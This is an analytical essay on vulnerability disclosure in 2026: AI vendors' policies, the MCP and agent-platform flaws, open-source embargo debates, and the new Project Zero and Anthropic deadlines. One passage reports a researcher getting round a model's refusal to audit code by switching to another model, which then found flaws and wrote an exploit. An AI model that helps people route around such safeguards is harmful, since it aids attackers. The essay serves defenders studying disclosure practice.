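Anthropic and Google both have channels for security reports, but Piao and colleagues found that 96 of the 264 AI vendors they studied had none. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The 103 vendors classed as restrictive include companies without a channel, so only about seven appear to have written policies that decline reports of AI flaws. The most common approach, taken by 115 companies, was to accept security reports without saying whether AI flaws count.

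Where policies did address AI, flaws that break ordinary security rules, such as access to someone else's data, were in scope 91% of the time, and prompt injection 71%. Jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safety rules, were in scope only 27% of the time, and hallucinations 17%. Many vendors declined OX's reports because they disagreed about who was responsible, even though remote code execution is a conventional security flaw and by this standard should have been accepted.

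OX Security lists 13 projects that rejected its findings, including products from Amazon, NVIDIA, GitHub and Google, and describes the list as partial. The vendors gave three kinds of reasons. Some said the product was meant to run code for its users. Others said they supplied only the connecting layer, and that the developers who used it were responsible. A third group said the code ran in a sandbox, where it couldn't reach other customers' data. OX accepted that the sandboxes protected data but said attackers could still use the computers for free, such as to mine cryptocurrency. The sandbox argument seems the best of the three, since it points to a limit on what an attacker can do and doesn't just assign blame.

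If these 13 were among the 30-odd disclosures, at least a third of the recipients declined. That share does not show how often vendors decline reports in general, because OX was asking many of them about the same disputed behaviour. Vendors' policies do not reliably predict their responses either, since a vendor may accept a type of flaw in principle and still reject a particular report.

When a vendor declines a report, the flaw also tends to be left without a CVE. The MCP project assigns CVEs when it publishes an advisory, and it does not publish advisories for behaviour it considers intended. OX therefore obtained CVEs for individual products. Its advisory now covers 17 products, 12 of which have CVEs. Langflow and Letta are among the five without one. Each of the 12 entries describes a fault in a single product, with little sign that a dozen others share its cause. OX Security's *MCP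 Security Alert* describes a flaw outside stdio that also had no CVE. It affected all versions of MarkItDown, a popular file-conversion tool, and allowed an attacker to read local files.

### When no fix is coming

An embargo may still be justified after a vendor has clearly refused to fix a flaw. OX used its 98 days to notify the makers of affected products, and some of them released fixes. A shorter embargo would have left LiteLLM's users, for example, with less protection. But the finder needs to say which fixes it is waiting for and stop waiting when nobody is working on them, because keeping the flaw secret from users would then benefit only the vendor's reputation.

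Declining a report differs from leaving it unanswered, as Cline did with Khan's, because a vendor that never answers might still fix the flaw once somebody reads the report. A vendor that calls the behaviour intended has made a decision, and it has little ground to object if others describe that behaviour publicly. Anthropic did not object when OX announced that it would publish.

The payment study might have used separate disclosure dates for its three recipients. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not refused, so there was a case for giving them until October. AP2 developers could have been warned soon after Google's decision and advised to add the missing checks before handling real payments. But the platforms had similar flaws, so a detailed account of AP2's would have suggested where to look in the others. Leaving the attack steps out of the warning would have reduced that risk.

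Whether to publish exploit code is a separate decision. If there will be no fix, a fixed delay helps users only if they can protect themselves in some other way. The finder should then wait until enough of them have done so, or not publish the code at all.

The usual argument for publishing an exploit, that it proves a doubted flaw is real, is also weak here. Anthropic did not dispute that the SDK would run any command, only that this was its fault, which no exploit could settle. OX's count of affected products was much better evidence because it showed how developers used the design.

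### Proposals for shared flaws

One proposal is to make it easier to reach everyone affected, since the work on the FLARE-AI reporting system found that recipients do not pass reports on by default. A shared system that sent one report to every affected vendor could have saved OX much of the work of contacting more than 30 projects. It might also have reached companies building on AP2, if they had registered with it. Piao and colleagues mention similar calls for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers, and relays that carry reports along the supply chain.

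Wider delivery also means more people could leak the details. A shared system would hold details of many unfixed flaws in one place, which would attract attackers. Sending most recipients a short notice first, with the flaw's consequence and a precaution, would be safer, with full details going only to those who confirm that they use the affected part. Even then, the system could not make anyone accept a report like those that Anthropic, LangChain and Google had received.

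A coordinator such as CERT/CC could help more with disputes, by giving a second opinion on whether users need a warning. Neither of OX's two main accounts mentions involving one. The CVE system can also mark an entry as disputed, which would suit the MCP design better than no entry. Administrators would see that the behaviour exists and that the vendor considers it intended, and could then decide whether to allow it.

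Clearer policies would also save time. The Model Context Protocol project publishes a list of behaviours that it will not treat as vulnerabilities. A finder who reads it can avoid weeks of argument and focus on the products that use stdio carelessly. Developers can use the list to see which protections they have to build themselves, although it doesn't make the design safer.

Users can sometimes protect themselves without the vendor's help. The payment study proposes a program that checks messages passing between an agent and the services it pays, and blocks those that fail. In the study's own tests, it stopped nearly all the attacks it was built for and none of 10,000 harmless requests. However, 14 of the 33 flaws are in parts of the platforms that the program can't monitor, and some of its checks work only if marketplaces start signing what they send. No outside group has tested it yet.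 If it works as described, its author should release it well before the exploit scripts, since users of a platform whose vendor declines to fix a flaw will need time to install it.

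## cohttp and the open-source debate of 2026: whether a fix can still be prepared in secret

An embargo on an open-source project can fail even when every recipient keeps quiet, because maintainers often write and review the fix in public. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, posted a fix for cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. About ten minutes later, requests testing for the same type of flaw reached his website. Users had to wait six days for a release they could install.

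In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) argues that embargoes no longer give users extra time. Other open-source maintainers had been debating this since April, when many of them were receiving more AI-assisted reports than they could handle.

### Six days between the fix and the release

The flaw let an outsider read files outside the folder a cohttp server was meant to share. Sapphire Livingstone found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), OCaml's official advisory, dates her private report to 11 August, the public fix to 14 August and the release to 20 August. Madhavapeddy posted the fix publicly so that other developers could check it, but did not draw attention to it. The release announcement, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, credits three other reviewers.

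He infers from the probes that automated programs watch public repositories for security fixes. That is plausible, since Google later found attackers using AI to build exploits from patches, but his logs are weak evidence. Scanners have sent requests like these to ordinary websites for years, and he doesn't say how many his site received before 14 August. An attacker who had read the fix would also have needed a reason to try his site, though his name on the proposed change might have been that reason. He doesn't report any successful probes.

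There is better evidence that the fix reached users slowly. OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) dates the CVE to 29 August, fifteen days after the fix became public. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* page still listed every cohttp package in that Linux distribution as vulnerable after that date, with no fixed version. An attacker who needed a week to write an exploit, rather than ten minutes, would still have had one before anyone who relied on Debian's packages got the fix.

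### What the AI agent needed to know

Madhavapeddy also tested how little an attacker would need to know. Before examining the proposed fix in detail, he asked an AI agent to check the affected code for problems in how the library handles file paths. Claude Fable refused because he did not have access through Project Glasswing. He switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found several related flaws, and his agent took under a minute to write an exploit to try on a local server.

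He calls this kind of hint a "rumour", but it correctly identified which code to search and what type of mistake to look for. He doesn't report running the agent without the hint, so his test doesn't establish how much it helped. Fang and colleagues, whom he cites, made that comparison in 2024 with 15 known flaws. Their GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the CVE description and one (7%) when it did not. A current model would presumably do much better without a description, but so large a difference is as much a reason to guard descriptions carefully as to give up on secrecy.

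Madhavapeddy also cites a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days, compared with about 63 days in 2018–19. An average can only be negative if attackers often strike before a patch exists, so this figure is little evidence of how fast they can work from a published fix. He also gives the example of marimo, a Python notebook. The first attempted attack on marimo came nine hours after the advisory, with no public proof of concept, according to Madhavapeddy. If that is right, it is better evidence of fast exploit development than Langflow, whose advisory contained a working exploit.

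Many agent platforms are as exposed as cohttp because their developers also work in public repositories. Langflow's fix had been public for eight days before the first recorded attack. OpenClaw's file flaw was the same type of mistake as cohttp's, and a file that an attacker reads on an agent platform may contain passwords or keys.

### The case for treating AI-found flaws as public

Jeremy Stanley, who helps coordinate vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, raised the question on the public mailing list oss-security on 28 April. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a large language model (LLM), in which case there was little point in keeping it under embargo.

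Stanley was partly worried that AI companies would train their models on maintainers' private questions, and that a model could later reveal an embargoed flaw to someone else. For now, this seems unlikely to happen before an embargo ends. Greg Dahlman (2026) replied that flaws disclosed to these lists can stay under embargo for at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a new model. Stanley's own projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, and colleagues told him that new data takes about six months to reach the public models.

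The more serious worry was that someone else would run the same tool and find the same flaw. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) argued that a maintainer can't know who else has found it without reporting it, and that one criminal among them is enough for an attack. He concluded that when secrecy slows the work down, projects should refuse embargoes for flaws found with LLMs and fix them in public.

Stanley described his projects' procedures as "bursting at the seams". Handling so many reports privately was causing accidents that broke embargoes before distributions had received enough warning. Only a few overworked people could see a private report, whereas a public one could attract help from the wider community. Many developers had also come to rely on AI models to write fixes and resisted being told not to use them on embargoed flaws.

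Willy Tarreau (2026), lead developer of the traffic-management software HAProxy, had already switched to removing unnecessary details from the notes that accompany a fix, merging the fix and issuing a release. In his view "embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed for as long as the maintainers wait. Alan Coopersmith (2026) listed the Linux kernel and three DNS servers, which help computers look up internet addresses, among the projects whose maintainers seemed to agree. Workload had earlier led some maintainers to reject embargoes. LWN reported that libxml2, a widely used library with very little funding, adopted a policy of no security embargoes in 2025.

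### How often people find the same flaw

The best evidence for Bachmeyer's argument comes from duplicate reports. Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws before the embargoes ended. Douglas Bagnall (2026), a maintainer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of the project's valid security bugs were reported more than once. The invalid reports had not yet repeated each other, which suggests that the duplicates came from real flaws rather than from a mistake the models share.

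In April, Willison quoted a similar account from Tarreau about the Linux kernel's security list. The list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, and perhaps ten a week over the previous year. In 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Cases of two people reporting the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before, now came up every day.

The maintainers are describing impressions, and none of them gives a count. Duplicate reports understate how often flaws are rediscovered, because attackers don't report the flaws they find. But they may exaggerate the danger for less prominent software. Samba and the Linux kernel attract many researchers, who probably use the same few models in similar ways. A small agent framework might go months before a second researcher examines it, but a popular one won't. Two companies' automated tools found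 OpenClaw's token flaw when the project was about two months old.

A company posting as ROI AI (2026) disputed the claim. It had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack, and nobody had told it that any were duplicates. A dozen reports are weak evidence, and Bachmeyer pointed out that overwhelmed maintainers may no longer tell reporters about duplicates. More importantly, the company was disappointed that OpenStack had made one of its serious findings public, and wrote that it would not have reported the flaw had it known OpenStack would do this. If many finders felt this way, a project that abolished embargoes would learn of fewer flaws.

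A project can use duplicate reports to decide how to handle a particular flaw. ROI AI saw them as a sign of which flaws to fix first. Bachmeyer partly agreed, but added that they might also be a reason to drop the embargo and work faster. Duplicates are a more practical guide than whether the finder used AI, which becomes less informative as most finders start to use it. The risk of rediscovery also grows with the length of the embargo, which matters for the deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic announced in November 2026.

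### The case for keeping some embargoes

Dahlman's main objection was that AI-assisted findings differ enormously in cost. Someone might have found a flaw by running a small free model on a desktop computer, or Anthropic might have spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing to find it, which few attackers could repeat. Tarreau replied that a determined researcher can run a small model many times and guide it to search further, and that larger models mostly find the same things faster.

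Which of them is right probably depends on the flaw. A maintainer could partly check this by having a cheap model audit the same code without any hints. If the model finds the flaw within a few attempts, attackers can too, and a long embargo makes little sense. If it fails, the result is much weaker evidence, because an attacker might give the model better instructions or more time.

Dahlman also doubted that abandoning embargoes would save any work. Somebody still has to write and test each fix, and public reports add interruptions because each one looks urgent. Stanley hoped public reports would bring in more people to help, but nobody in the discussion offered figures on whether they do.

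Bagnall made the strongest argument for coordination, although he accepted that rediscovery was common. He argued that AI models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, so it matters more that everyone who ships the software can release the fix at the same time. He was mainly concerned about opportunistic attackers with little skill, who may now be able to build an exploit with just a public fix and a capable model.

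He added that different projects may need different procedures. Engineers at his company seem to spend all their time planning OpenStack upgrades, while their own workstations install some updates automatically. Agent platforms differ in the same way. A coding agent that updates itself can protect users within hours of a public fix, so its maintainers lose little by publishing early. A company that has built its customer service on a framework may need days of testing and would benefit more from advance notice.

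On 29 April, a day after raising the question, Stanley wrote that for now he would keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about using shared AI services on embargoed flaws. In late May, Samba was "continuing to muddle along more or less as before".

### Whether the Copy Fail and PHP embargoes held

Copy Fail was a serious flaw in the Linux kernel that became public in spring 2026, when its finders released a polished write-up with exploit code. As far as is known, the flaw stayed secret until then. But the finders had not told the private mailing list that gives Linux distributions advance warning of such flaws, and the CVE came late. The kernel's developers already had a fix, but distributions can't recognise every important fix on their own, since Debian alone contains about 40,000 source packages. The embargo therefore kept the flaw from the distributions,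 which most users depend on for updates.

About a week later, an attempt to keep quiet about a follow-up fix failed. The researcher wanted the fix to be public, while those who could act on it agreed not to discuss the problem's severity for a few days. Somebody else noticed the change, worked out what it meant and posted about it. The people involved then treated the embargo as over, and the full details came out. This is firmer evidence than the cohttp probes that outsiders recognise unannounced security fixes.

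The PHP embargo lasted much longer and very nearly held. The cloud security company Wiz found a flaw in the language on 19 August, using its own software and two commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within two days it confirmed that an attacker could run commands on sites built with Drupal and WordPress without logging in. According to the timeline that Willison reproduces, Wiz reported its findings on 24 August and the patch came out on 21 October, 58 days later.

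On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the CVE numbers of the two PHP flaws started to circulate online with the wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details. The PHP project published its advance notice early, at 19:30, and moved the release forward by a day. At around 20:00, Calif, another security company that had reported the issues, mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The video disappeared, but copies spread, and the PHP Foundation believes they helped other people write exploits sooner. The patch was due at 14:00 the next day, about 18 hours after the video.

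The technical details therefore stayed secret for 57 days, even though Wiz had used models available to others and at least one other company had reported the issues. Willison dates the first circulating exploits to the night of the leak. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that AI-found flaws are already public. Under Bachmeyer's rule, PHP would have worked on the fix in public from the start, and attackers could have targeted a huge number of websites until it was ready. Some attacker may have known of the flaws and kept quiet, but secrecy seems to have protected PHP's users well for most of the 57 days.

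PHP could also have made the embargo much shorter. It took 28 days to acknowledge Wiz's report and start on a coordinated fix. If it had started at once and the fix had still taken 30 days, the patch would have been out by about 23 September, four weeks before anything leaked.

### Private fixes, public fixes and faster updates

Maintainers have proposed or tried four main ways of handling the problem, and they can combine some of them.

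| Approach | When attackers can start | When users are protected |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the fix privately | At release, unless something leaks or they find the flaw themselves | When they install the release |
| Work on the fix in public | When the report or the fix appears | When they install the release, which may come out sooner |
| Release updates more often | When each fix appears | Sooner, if the updates install automatically |
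| Offer a temporary protection before the patch | When the protection appears, if it reveals the type of flaw | As soon as they apply it |

A small team can still prepare fixes in private. In September 2026, Willison and Alex Garcia used three AI models to audit Datasette, an open-source tool for publishing data. They spent almost a week on the fixes in a shared private repository, then released them all together. For each flaw, one of them wrote a test that demonstrated it and the other wrote the fix, so two people had looked at every problem.

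Larger projects find this harder. According to a Japanese summary by technews (2026), Madhavapeddy complains that the temporary private copies GitHub provides for security work can't run a project's automated tests, accept only one proposed change, and make it awkward to add reviewers. He also thinks the description of a flaw needs more protection than the patch. The kernel episode suggests that the patch needs protection too, since a capable reader can work out the description from it.

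Developers who prepare a fix in private also have to decide whom to warn. The developers of Wasmtime, which runs programs in an isolated environment, discussed replacing their public notices of upcoming security releases with a private list. The Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2026), a log of their chat, records a suggestion to admit anyone with a plausible production use. A private list would avoid telling attackers that a fix was coming, but each new member could leak the news, as somebody did with PHP.

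Daniel Stenberg, who leads cURL, was receiving about ten reports a day in October and had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting. He announced that from 26 October the project would handle flaws of low or medium severity in the open and keep only high and critical ones private (Stenberg, 2026). In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) urged other projects to adopt a similar policy because they were "drowning in vulnerability reports".

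By 14 November, Stenberg had received more than 50 public reports. He had also joined an Anthropic programme that scans important open-source projects, and he posted all 45 of its cURL findings on GitHub. At that point the project had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered nearly all the others ordinary bugs. His update mentions no attacks that used the public reports, but the policy was less than a month old.

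Dividing flaws by severity makes more sense than dividing them by whether the finder used AI, because it reserves secrecy for the flaws whose leak would do the most harm. But this approach would be riskier for agent platforms, where attackers often combine several modest weaknesses, as with Cline's shared cache and OpenClaw's missing check on connections. A reporter might rate one such weakness as medium and publish it before anyone had noticed what it could do when combined with another.

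Tarreau's method is to publish the fix without explaining it. In a message that Ruano Rincón (2026) quotes, Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also hides security fixes from the people who build other products on the software. Attackers may be less affected, since one developer who built a tool to detect unannounced security fixes says that recent AI models recognise them quite reliably, even among routine changes. The method still has the advantage that the release follows the fix immediately, whereas cohttp's fix was visible for six days before users could install it, and Langflow's for much longer. Maintainers can avoid that gap by finishing their review in private and publishing the fix and the release together.

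More frequent releases shorten the wait for a fix but don't ensure that anyone installs it. Madhavapeddy points to Chrome, which now issues security updates every week and can apply some without a restart. Google controls how those updates reach people, but the maintainers of a library like cohttp depend on other developers, who have built it into their own products and have to update those separately. Willison (2026), in a note on Madhavapeddy's post, quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. His project had received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. GitHub's time to assign a CVE had also grown from two or three days to three to four weeks, so he was publishing fixes without one, and scanning tools could miss them.

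Installing every update immediately is also risky, as the tampered version of Cline showed. Willison recommends waiting a few days before adopting new releases of software components, in the hope that somebody else will notice a malicious one. Waiting helps protect users against releases published with stolen credentials, but it leaves them exposed to attackers who build exploits from patches. Maintainers can reduce this conflict by clearly marking urgent security releases, so that users can make an exception for them. Tarreau's unexplained fixes make this harder.

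Temporary protection can work faster than any release. For cohttp, a filter in front of the server could have cleaned up the disguised file paths before they reached the faulty code. Madhavapeddy notes that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, gave its customers such a rule during the 2021 Log4Shell emergency. Open-source projects have no comparable way to send a rule to everyone who runs their software, and he would like one that works within seconds.

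Around the beginning of June 2026, researchers published a write-up of a flaw that several web servers shared, including temporary measures users could take to protect themselves. The researchers had used a fix that was already public to discover that Microsoft's IIS, Envoy and Pingora were vulnerable. They notified the maintainers but did not wait for every patch before publishing, because they thought attackers could quickly make the same discovery.

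Agent platforms suit this approach in some ways, because their users can often switch off a component, put the server behind a login or take away the agent's access to passwords. But many people run an agent at home with no filter in front of it and nobody watching for notices. For them, the maintainers would have to build the protection into the platform, for example by having the platform switch off a vulnerable component when the project publishes a signed warning. An attacker who stole the signing key could then disable parts of every installation, but that would usually do less damage than a malicious update.

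## Project Zero and Anthropic, November 2026: two new sets of deadlines

Google's Project Zero and Anthropic, which both look for flaws in other people's software, shortened the time they keep their findings private. Project Zero announced its new deadlines on 13 November 2026 and Anthropic followed three days later, while open-source maintainers were arguing about whether anyone could still prepare a fix in secret. Both organisations expect AI models to lead other people to the same flaws much sooner than before. They disagree about whether users still benefit when a finder withholds the details for a few weeks after a patch.

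The deadlines apply only to reports that these organisations send to others. Anthropic has a separate policy for flaws in its own products, so the new rules would not have applied to OX Security's report on MCP.

### Project Zero's fixed date

Under its new "Full X" policy, Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a fix. X is currently 90, and will drop to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the example of a vendor that releases a patch on day 47. The details still appear on day 90, whereas under 90+30 they would have appeared on day 77.

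Users no longer get a set period to update, nor do vendors get a 14-day grace period when a fix is nearly ready. Under the old rule, a vendor that used the grace period left its users less time to update before the details were published. In an example from Willis (2021), the vendor releases a fix on day 100 and the details follow on day 120 instead of day 130.

Project Zero tried a similar rule in 2020. One benefit, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, was that Project Zero could note an incomplete fix in the original report before anything became public. That can be useful in cases like Langflow's 1.8.2 release, which was still vulnerable.

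Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives several reasons for returning to a fixed date. Attackers can find and exploit flaws faster with AI models, and different people are more likely to find the same flaw independently. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it can't keep negotiating with vendors over each one. Project Zero and vendors can also automate a date that depends only on when the report arrived.

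A fixed date also avoids arguments over whether a vendor has fixed a flaw. Silvanovich writes that such arguments are hardest to settle when the code runs on the vendor's servers and outsiders can't inspect it. Many agent platforms work this way, and fixes for prompt injection are especially open to dispute. Project Zero will still check fixes and tell vendors when they fail, but the result will not change the publication date.

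### Anthropic's two stages

Anthropic's rules apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to share details of high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and of all others after 45 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. It generally holds back full technical details for 30 days after a patch, so that users can install it before details of how to exploit the flaw are public.

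Until the end of 2026, the deadline is 90 days whatever the severity, and the wait after a patch is 45 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old deadline assumed people would write fixes at human speed and would rarely find the same flaws independently. Models can now help with the fixes, and Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, though it doesn't say how much more.

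The two policies treat special cases differently.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| More time for a vendor | Only in rare cases, to prevent widespread harm | 14 days on request, if the vendor is making progress |
| Attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| The vendor does not answer | No special rule | Tries to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days |
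| Somebody else publishes the details | Can publish at once | May shorten the wait after a patch |
| The vendor wants earlier publication | Publishes | No specific rule |
| Severity | Does not affect the date | High and critical flaws have the shorter deadline |

Project Zero has made exceptions five times in 12 years. Its longest delay was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors. Anthropic is more flexible and will negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a specification. If the same mistake affects many projects, it aims to give every maintainer the necessary information before publishing. Flaws in agent protocols could both require a specification change and affect many projects.

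Anthropic's new timetable does not cover flaws that an AI model found and no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, its free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to these flaws.

### One flaw under three rules

Suppose a finder reports a serious flaw on 1 March 2027, when Project Zero's deadline will be 60 days. The table shows when the details would become public if the vendor released a patch on day 20 (21 March), and if it never released one.

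| Rule | Patch on day 20 | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Old 90+30 | Day 50 (20 April) | Day 90 (30 May) |
| Project Zero, Full 60 | Day 60 (30 April) | Day 60 (30 April) |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | First details on day 20 (21 March), full details on day 50 (20 April) | Day 30 (31 March) |

If the vendor never releases a patch, the flaw becomes public much sooner under both new policies than under 90+30. Anthropic could extend the deadline to 14 April if the vendor was working on a fix and asked for more time. If the vendor did not answer, Anthropic would try to involve a coordinator on 16 March. Anthropic does not say how much it would reveal about a flaw still unpatched at the deadline. The 30-day wait for full details would not apply, because it starts when a patch is released.

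If the vendor is quick, Project Zero's new rule keeps the details private ten days longer than the old one did. The difference is larger under the present 90-day deadline, when a patch on day 20 leads to publication on day 90 instead of day 50. For a patch on day p, the old rule published on day p + 30 and the new one publishes on day X, so the details stay private longer whenever

p < X − 30

Full 90 is more lenient than 90+30 towards vendors that release a patch before day 60, and Full 60 is more lenient towards those that release one before day 30. Full 30, the 2028 deadline, will be stricter than 90+30 for every vendor.

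Users have X − p days to update before the details appear. That is 40 days in the example, but it would be only one day if the vendor released the patch on day 59. From 2028, a patch on day 20 will leave ten days. Anthropic's rule gives users about 30 days in all three cases, if the patch arrives before Anthropic's deadline. The time to update matters mainly to users of self-installed agents such as OpenClaw.

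### The chance that somebody else finds the flaw

Both organisations cite rediscovery to justify shorter deadlines, but neither gives a rate. Project Zero (2019) wrote only, in its FAQ, that attackers find the same flaws "regularly enough to factor into our disclosure policy". A simple calculation shows how much the case for a short deadline depends on that rate.

If other people find a given flaw at a constant average rate of λ per day, the chance that at least one of them does so within T days is

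P(T) = 1 − e^(−λT)

If a flaw has a 15% chance of rediscovery within a year, an assumption chosen for illustration, then λ = −ln(0.85)/365, or about 0.00045 per day. If other people rediscover a third of flaws within 90 days, then λ = −ln(2/3)/90, about ten times as high. The one-third figure comes from the Samba maintainer's rough estimate of duplicate reports, which had no time limit, so the 90 days are also an assumption.

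| Days kept private | 15% within a year | A third within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3% | 13% |
| 45 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 24% |
| 90 | 3.9% | 33% |

Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would prevent rediscovery during the embargo for fewer than three in a hundred flaws at the lower rate and about 21 in a hundred at the higher rate.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, that people search independently, and that nobody else knew of the flaw when the finder reported it. But people find the easy flaws first. If a third are refound within 90 days, more than 13% are probably refound within the first 30, so the shorter deadline prevents fewer rediscoveries during the embargo than the table suggests. Improvements in AI models would have the opposite effect, because the rate of rediscovery would rise during the embargo. The formula also counts everyone who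 finds the flaw, including the many researchers who will report it.

The calculation also leaves out the effect of publishing at the deadline. If a vendor needs 90 days to fix a flaw whatever the finder does, publishing on day 30 reveals it to every attacker 60 days before the patch. If the finder waits those 60 days, there is only a 2.6% or 24% chance that somebody else finds it. Waiting is safer for that vendor's users unless they can protect themselves without a patch. A shorter deadline has to offset this harm by getting other vendors to work faster.

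A flaw counts as exposed here if anyone besides the finder and the vendor learns of it before it is fixed. Among flaws that vendors would otherwise have fixed between day 30 and day 90, a 30-day deadline exposes fewer only if it gets vendors to fix at least 76% of them by day 30 at the higher rate, or 97% at the lower rate. This measure is crude. A researcher's quiet rediscovery is much less dangerous than a public report, but an attacker who finds a flaw on day 5 can use it for much longer than one who reads about it a week before the patch.

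Anthropic's own records contain some signs of rediscovery. VulnCheck found that patches for several flaws seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported them. In one case, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic presumably knows how many of its reports duplicated someone else's, and publishing that number with dates would make its argument much easier to judge.

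### Whether to hold back details after a patch

Project Zero based its policy on the assumption that attackers can immediately turn a patch into an exploit. Silvanovich calls this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", and argues that giving users a month to update before publishing details can create a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic shortened its wait from 45 days to 30 but still expects the wait to benefit users.

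The evidence from 2026 supports each of them for a different group of attackers. Anthropic's 30-day period would not have slowed the operators of exploit_agent, but it would keep a finished exploit from less capable attackers, such as those behind the failed PHP exploits, for that time. Organisations in Kenna Security's data took about as long to fix half of their vulnerable machines.

Project Zero's position is also odd, because if attackers learn everything from the patch, keeping the details private for 40 more days withholds them mainly from defenders. Project Zero used to make this argument, writing that attackers study patches closely and that defenders usually lack the resources to do the same. The long wait after a quick patch seems to be a side effect of having a single date. A vendor can avoid it by asking Project Zero to publish early, though few are likely to, because publication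 would draw more attention to a flaw in their own product.

Anthropic's rule has the opposite weakness, because someone must decide when a patch exists. That is easy for a file path bug but much harder for a filter against prompt injection. A vendor could release a partial fix on day 29 and expect another month before full details appeared. Anthropic can shorten the wait, but its stated reasons are that the details are already public or that defenders need them against an attack in progress.

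Companies that build on an agent framework face a further delay. Willis (2025) calls it the "upstream patch gap", the time between a fix in the original software and its arrival in products that depend on it. If a framework's maintainers release a fix on day 55 of a 60-day deadline, those companies have five days to release their own updates before Project Zero publishes. Project Zero gives them some warning by announcing the vendor, the product and the date soon after each report. A company that sees its framework on the list can plan an update, although it won't know which part of the framework is affected.

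Project Zero had also made a general case for publishing exploit code before the new deadlines. It argued that its demonstrations rarely work as attacks without substantial further effort, because it typically discloses one of the several flaws that a complete attack needs. The demonstrations also help defenders recognise attacks and check fixes. The argument is persuasive for a web browser or a phone, where an attacker may have to get past several layers of protection.

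This argument is less persuasive for agent platforms. According to the same answers, attackers who reuse published flaws prefer design and logic errors that take little extra work to exploit. Many of the flaws in Langflow, OpenClaw and the products built on MCP were of this kind. Neither organisation has a separate rule for such flaws, though Anthropic's wait would at least delay the exploit's release.

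### Objections from vendors and maintainers

Before setting its timetable, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. Silvanovich reports that they worried most that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also feared that engineers would fix Project Zero's findings before more serious flaws that had no deadline, and that some vendors would stop trying if they couldn't finish in time. Project Zero responded by lowering the deadline in steps.

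Project Zero's older figures suggest that the first worry is justified. Between February 2015, when it introduced the grace period, and July 2025, vendors dealt with 1,927 flaws. They fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the 14 extra days, which left 60 that became public without a patch. If they had worked at the same speed without a grace period, Project Zero would have published 298 flaws before a fix, or 15% instead of 3%. Some vendors probably used the extra days only because they could. But these vendors had 90 days before the grace period began, and from 2028 they will have 30.

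This also weakens Project Zero's earlier argument that publishing unfixed flaws did not noticeably help attackers. Part of its reasoning was that there were few such flaws and that a patch usually followed soon after. If many vendors miss the 30-day deadline, neither will be true. Vendors have responded well to pressure in the past, though. Project Zero says many fixes took more than six months before it set deadlines. One vendor's response time later improved by 40%, and another doubled how often it released security updates.

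Volunteer maintainers can't always hire people to meet a deadline. Early in Anthropic's programme, eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. Fixes for serious flaws took about two weeks on average, which is less than a 30-day deadline allows, but that average presumably excludes the flaws that were still unpatched. The Atlantic Council argues more generally that efforts to secure open-source software by finding and disclosing flaws are likely to fail if they ignore whether projects can respond.

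Anthropic has tried to meet this objection by including a suggested patch or another protection where it can, and by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch of reports. It also offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription. These measures help more with writing a fix than with reviewing, testing and releasing it. A project with one active maintainer might still struggle with three serious reports in the same month.

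The two organisations also disagree about less serious flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so it should not change the deadline. Anthropic gives maintainers 15 more days for flaws below high severity and usually accepts their rating, so a maintainer can gain time by rating a flaw lower. At cURL, Stenberg instead began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public immediately. Anthropic seems to base its timing on how urgently a flaw needs fixing, while Stenberg based his on how much damage an early leak would do. Stenberg's approach saves an overworked project more effort.

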